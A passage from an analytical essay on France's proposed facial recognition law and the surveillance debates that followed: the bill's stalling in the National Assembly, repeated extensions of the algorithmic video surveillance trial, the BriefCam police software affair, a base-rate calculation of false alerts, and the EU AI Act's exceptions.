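LQDN also fears that people will get used to the technology, so it objects even to authentication, including phone unlocking and airport gates. It considers none of these uses necessary and sees them as a first step towards wider use. On that view, both article 2 and the bill's exemption for people who consent would have been mistakes. Some politicians do reason as LQDN suspects. Tréguer quotes Darmanin comparing the hour and a half needed to get through the main Paris airport with ten minutes in Dubai, which has facial recognition. The Sénat's inquiry noted that users at the 2020 French Open tennis tournament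 often saw a facial recognition system as a service, and took this as a reason to give such systems a legal basis.

It is less clear whether convenience at a gate makes people accept cameras in the street. Cédric O, then the junior minister for digital affairs, told the inquiry that people who use the technology without a second thought as consumers say they are totally opposed to it as citizens. He meant this as a criticism, but if he was right, years of unlocking their phones with it had not yet ended their opposition.

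### Who wants the technology

Tréguer describes facial recognition as a political project of Emmanuel Macron's governments, which have worked with companies and scientists to prepare for it. In 2019, O told *Le Monde* that France should experiment with facial recognition "so that our manufacturers can make progress". Public research programmes and tax credits pay for a significant part of development at companies such as Idemia and Thales. Tréguer puts the world market's growth at 16 per cent in a year and expects it to reach $12 billion in 2028. LQDN's article of March 2023, on Reclaim Your Face, adds that the start-up XXII announced it had raised 22 million euros before parliament had finished with the Olympics law.

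The sponsors of the Senate bill were open about their industrial aims. The inquiry visited Thales and heard Idemia, Amazon and Microsoft, though it also heard critics. But a measure that enriches a manufacturer can still help find a kidnapped child. The industrial argument is a better reason to ask who would have judged the trial's results than to reject the trial. The Senate's check on developers' conflicts of interest partly addressed that concern, and an evaluator independent of both the companies and the ministry would have done more.

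### A system for a later government

At the 2019 meeting, Tréguer and his colleague told the audience that if their grandparents had been surrounded by these technologies in the early 1940s, they could not have stayed in hiding for long or organised a resistance to the Nazis. Tréguer concludes that facial recognition is incompatible with democratic ways of life.

None of the bill's safeguards would have met this objection, because a government of that kind could have repealed them all. Better software also makes the objection stronger. But Tréguer's point about equipment complicates it. If the cameras, the photographs and the algorithms are already there, an authoritarian government would inherit them whether or not the Senate had its trial. The bill would have added software tuned to French streets and officers with experience of live recognition, which might have saved such a government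 some time. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies dismantling the TES and much of the camera network, and defeating one bill would have been a small part of that.

### Amnesty, the LDH and the case for better rules

Bas's list gives only the names of Amnesty and the LDH, not what they asked the committee to change. The LDH had signed the submission on the Olympics law with LQDN, including its arguments about necessity and trained algorithms. Both Amnesty and the LDH are partners of Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. They are therefore unlikely to support scanning crowds, but this does not show whether they would have accepted a judge-approved search of recorded images in a murder case. LQDN goes further than the campaign in at least one respect, because it also objects to people using biometrics to unlock their own phones, which is not mass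 surveillance.

LQDN does not accept that fundamental rights and security can be reconciled when biometric recognition is used in public space. Others wanted to regulate the technology. In a 2022 paper, the Banque des Territoires, a public financial institution, asked how France could reconcile the two.

A bill could have met most of LQDN's practical criticisms by requiring signs at every camera, destruction of the software after three years and an independent evaluation. The state would still have measured the faces of tens of thousands of people whom nobody suspected, before anyone had shown that this was necessary. Someone who thinks the state may never do that has to reject every version of articles 5 and 6. The case for rejecting article 3 outright is weaker, because investigators already have the images and a judge or prosecutor has to agree, and it depends more on what might come later.

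LQDN's refusal also has a drawback that it says little about in its texts. Even Durain accepted that recognition would help to find an abducted child, a case that Tréguer's essay does not discuss. Tréguer could argue that a few rescues do not justify the loss of anonymity for everyone, and many people might agree, but he would need to make that argument explicitly.

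## What happened after the Senate vote, and which side it supports

### The bill in the National Assembly

The Senate sent the bill to the National Assembly on the day of the vote, 12 June 2023. The Assembly registered it as no. 1342 and referred it to its law committee. President Macron dissolved the Assembly a year later, which ended all pending business. The president of the Senate then sent the same text again, and the Assembly registered it as no. 117 on 23 July 2024 and returned it to the law committee. Deputies do not seem to have taken it any further.

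The bill had already spent a year with the committee when the Assembly was dissolved, and the new Assembly had it almost from the start, so the dissolution explains little of the delay. The calendar does not explain it much better, because the Paris Games and the negotiations on the European regulation, which were reasons to wait in 2023, were over by the autumn of 2024.

More probably, nobody who controlled the Assembly's agenda wanted the bill. The government had declined to support it in the Senate, where the government's closest allies voted against it. Ministers had also publicly opposed biometric identification. Tréguer quotes the sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, telling parliament during the debates on the Olympics law that the government did not want it, "either now or in the future".

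Public resistance may have played a part. Tréguer writes that Macron's governments repeatedly postponed facial recognition because they feared an outcry. He cites Cédric O, who admitted before the 2022 presidential election that the government had prioritized other issues, partly because the subject was so sensitive. O also accused "libertarian NGOs" of creating a climate of "psychosis", which suggests he thought they had some influence. But he was speaking a year before the Senate vote, about an earlier plan to try facial recognition at the Games. Nobody seems to credit LQDN's campaign with stopping the Senate bill, and Tréguer's essay does not mention the bill.

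### A trial that parliament kept extending

The sponsors had argued that a trial would lapse unless parliament voted again. The Olympics trial of algorithmic video surveillance worked the same way, with an original end date of 31 March 2025.

Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police prefect, told deputies in September 2024 that he wanted to make the technology permanent. Martin, Panot and colleagues (2025), deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise, object in their bill to ban facial recognition, *Proposition de loi visant à l’interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*, that he gave no objective data on its effectiveness.

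Parliament then voted to extend the trial to 2027 in a law on transport safety. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a submission on another law. The trial had no legal basis for almost a year, until parliament revived it in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games. The expiry date therefore took effect only because parliament had put the extension in an unrelated law.

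By then a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux had evaluated the trial, and both chambers had made their own inquiries. Véronique Riotton, the law committee's rapporteur on the security articles of the Winter Games bill, summarised the results and supported an extension in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 21* (2025). Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, who had written two Senate reports on the subject, also summarised the results but opposed a further extension in a debate that the Sénat recorded on 20 May 2026.

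| What the software looked for | Riotton, for extending the trial | De La Gontrie, against |
|---|---|---|
| People in a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | Worked |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Not mentioned |
| Density of a crowd | Broadly satisfactory | Not mentioned |
| Crowd movements | Not mentioned | Failed, or very uncertain or uneven |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Failed, or very uncertain or uneven |
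| Weapons | Uneven | Failed, or very uncertain or uneven |
| Fires | Not mentioned | Very unsatisfactory; it sometimes took a traffic light for a fire |

The two accounts are compatible. Nuñez, who had become interior minister, told the Senate that the system had performed very well for at least half of the eight kinds of detection, which roughly matches the table. Stéphane Mazars, a deputy from the president's party who had sat on the Vigouroux committee, saw real benefits but conceded that local authorities had hardly used the software and that its effectiveness needed closer study.

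Supporters of an extension blamed the weak results on a lack of time to choose and adjust the software. They also said the cameras were less useful because so many police were on duty at the Games. Both explanations are plausible, and more work might well improve a program's ability to distinguish traffic lights from fires. But the CNIL had advised against making permanent any use that had proved ineffective. According to Sandra Regol, an Ecologist deputy who had also sat on the Vigouroux committee, CNIL officials said there was no need to test such uses again. The government chooses the uses by decree, so parliament renewed the whole trial rather than just the parts that had worked.

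The Vigouroux committee also found that the public was insufficiently informed. Passengers may therefore not have known the software was there, which makes the lack of complaints to users' associations less reassuring than Éric Martineau, a centrist deputy, took it to be.

The Winter Games law was an odd place for the extension, because the trial would end before the 2030 Games. Riotton told the committee that it would stop in 2028, while other deputies said 2027. Jordan Guitton of the far-right Rassemblement national, who favoured the technology, complained that a text about 2030 was being used to authorise cameras years earlier. Riotton thought the period about right because a trial should not drag on. Parliament could then adopt the system generally or abandon it.

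On 12 May 2026, less than two months after the Winter Games law, a senator proposed a bill to allow the general use of algorithmic video surveillance, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026). Eight days later, the Senate approved another extension in RIPOST, the government's wide-ranging public order bill. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

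According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Article 50 prolongs the trial to 2030 and expands it from events to the surroundings of buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The interior minister draws up the list of places. Authorisations there can last three months and are renewable for as long as the threat persists, which LQDN considers close to permanent. Parliament did tighten the Senate's version, which would have let authorisations run for as long as the permit for the cameras.

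Nuñez told the Senate that the list would be precise and might include the Louvre, but would not include museums in general. LQDN is sceptical because the authorities have already found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches.

The record favours LQDN on whether trials stay temporary. Parliament did vote each time, as Bas had said it would have to, and it had an evaluation to read, but it responded to mixed results with a longer and wider trial. Even de La Gontrie's Senate inquiry had recommended continuing it, as Isabelle Florennes, the rapporteur on the RIPOST bill, reminded her. If the facial recognition bill had become law at the end of 2023, its three-year trial would run out at the end of 2026. It is hard to believe that the same parliament would have let the powers lapse because the results were unclear.

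This is only indirect evidence about facial recognition, because the Olympics law bans the use of biometric data. The RIPOST text that the Senate debated changed the places and durations but kept that ban. A withdrawn amendment to allow similar software in shops also repeated the ban in full. Parliament might have been stricter about renewing a system that identifies people. Martin and colleagues think the two kinds of software differ less than they appear to, because the same companies generally make both with the same image-analysis algorithms, and users often only have to switch on an option.

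### BriefCam and the limits of the law

In November 2023, five months after the Senate vote, Disclose reported that the national police had been using BriefCam, an Israeli video analysis program, since 2015 without a legal framework and without telling the CNIL. Its facial recognition function had been active by default since 2018. Martin and colleagues add that the interior minister promised an independent administrative inquiry, with public conclusions within three months. In April 2025, they complained that no decision or penalty had followed.

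A committee report of the Assemblée nationale explains that investigators in a criminal case can lawfully use such software to automatically analyse recorded images in response to a judicial request, under the CNIL's supervision. The scandal was that the police had a face-matching function running and had not told the CNIL.

Towns were using this kind of software too. Thomas Dossus told the Senate in May 2026 that the CNIL had issued formal notices to the interior ministry and six communes over BriefCam and similar programs. The administrative court in Grenoble had also ordered the town of Moirans to stop using BriefCam immediately. Dossus proposed explicitly banning local authorities from any use outside the trial or, failing that, requiring them to declare it. Nuñez answered that such use was already illegal, and the Senate rejected both amendments.

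When another Ecologist, Guy Benarroche, asked what the state was doing about towns that broke the law, Nuñez said only that they risked criminal penalties. Dossus recalled that Darmanin, as interior minister, had said he could not control the practice because local authorities govern themselves. If both ministers were right, the towns were committing an offence that the ministry believed it could not prevent.

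NEO is the tool that Lavrilleux says police use illegally on their phones. According to La Brèche, all police officers and gendarmes have it on their work phones, which makes it harder to treat BriefCam as an isolated lapse.

The bill's sponsors could cite the BriefCam affair as proof that they were right. Bas had warned that gaps in the law let new uses spread, and a law requiring logs and regular inspections might have exposed the police's use of BriefCam sooner. But according to Disclose, the police had kept the CNIL uninformed for eight years under the existing rules. The bill's closed lists and personal authorisations would have depended on the good faith of some of the same services.

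The affair is also awkward for LQDN, since police who ignore a supervisor might ignore a ban too. A complete ban would at least be easier to enforce, because an inspector who found a face-matching function on a police computer would not have to work out whether a prosecutor had approved each search. The bill by Martin and colleagues would have made enforcement easier still, because it forbids installing or activating facial recognition as well as using it.

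Courts can enforce the limits when a case reaches them. Martin and colleagues recall that the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region wanted facial recognition in two secondary schools in 2018, but the administrative court in Marseille annulled the plan. The region had acted openly, but journalists had to reveal what the police were doing with BriefCam.

A year after that revelation, deputies were considering a trial of analysis software on images requested in criminal inquiries. La Quadrature du Net opposed this proposal in its note on the transport safety bill. Parliament was again being asked to authorise a kind of software that the police already had. Article 4 A would have done much the same for the TAJ.

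### False alerts in a crowd of 60,000

The sponsors' central claim was that a trial would show whether live recognition was worth having, but events in France since 2023 have not settled that question. As Tréguer explains, French law lets the police use facial recognition only after the fact, so they have no lawful results from live use. The Olympics trial produced none either. Élisa Martin told deputies that the Vigouroux report counted 62 false positives, but these did not involve faces, and an error rate cannot be calculated without the total number of alerts.

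A simple calculation shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose 60,000 people enter a stadium and one of them is on the police list. The number of false alerts is roughly the crowd size multiplied by the share of innocent people the software wrongly flags. The last column assumes the software never misses the suspect.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alerts | Chance that a given alert is correct |
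|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 63% |

These rates are illustrative, and the first is the least favourable reading of Daubresse's 99 per cent. Officers could hardly check 600 people at the gates. They could check six, but most alerts would still be for the wrong person.

The length of the list matters as much as the quality of the software, because the software compares each face with every template on the list. If it makes one false match in a million comparisons, a list of ten people produces an average of 0.6 false alerts in this crowd, and a list of 10,000 produces about 600. The closed lists in articles 5 and 6 would have reduced errors if they stayed short. Police can also require a closer match before the software raises an alert, but it will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

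There is little evidence on the benefits. Martin and colleagues cite domestic intelligence service figures attributing 98 per cent of the foiled attacks in France between 2013 and 2019 to human intelligence. Since the police had no lawful live recognition in those years, we can infer little from this about what the technology could have added. They also cite the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, which in 2020 found no overall correlation between video surveillance and street crime or the share of cases solved. This finding is a good reason to doubt general claims about cameras, but it does not measure how well a search for one known person at one stadium would work.

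### European rules and French proposals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, in principle bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public space. According to Tréguer, the exceptions include preventing a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack and finding suspects in a range of offences punishable by more than four years in prison, such as sabotage. Police can use these exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it, which France has not done.

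Tréguer writes, citing an investigation by Disclose, that France pressed other member states to spare the police from strict limits in these rules, and largely succeeded. It did so without the Senate bill, so Daubresse's fear that France would have no say was unfounded, and the argument that France needed to legislate first now looks weak.

The exceptions for suspects also seem wider than the short list of offences in article 6 of the bill. Tréguer adds that France won an exemption for police software that infers people's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 1 of the bill would have banned all sorting of people by their biometric data. LQDN had good reasons to oppose the bill's exceptions, but France lost a worthwhile ban along with the rest of the bill.

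In May 2025 Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced a working group to create a legal framework for real-time recognition. He had said in 2022 that he opposed facial recognition. Bruno Retailleau, his successor at the interior ministry, then called for "highly regulated" use in criminal investigations. The working group does not seem to have produced a bill.

The proposal by Martin and colleagues had reached the Assembly a month earlier, on 17 April, as no. 1317. It went to the same law committee as the Senate bill and comes much closer to LQDN's position, since it makes no exceptions for the police or for consent. The ban applies to identification, but the definition of facial recognition also includes authentication, so a court might have to decide whether airport gates were still legal. The proposal covers only faces, whereas the Senate's ban also covered other biometric data. It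 has not become law either.

The tone of debate has shifted a little. In 2023 Durain wondered how long French politicians would keep rejecting the Chinese model. In May 2026 Vincent Louault, a senator who supported the algorithmic cameras, told the Sénat that China had many faults but its sense of security was wonderful. Left-wing senators responded with laughter and ironic applause.

Darmanin's plan in the autumn of 2026 to identify protesters by facial recognition was more serious. La Quadrature du Net responded to it on 2 November. According to Tréguer, the law allowed police to do this only by searching the TAJ in a criminal investigation. The Senate bill would not have stopped those searches. Article 3 would have excluded minor offences at a demonstration from the new searches of recorded images, but article 4 A set no such threshold for searches of the TAJ.
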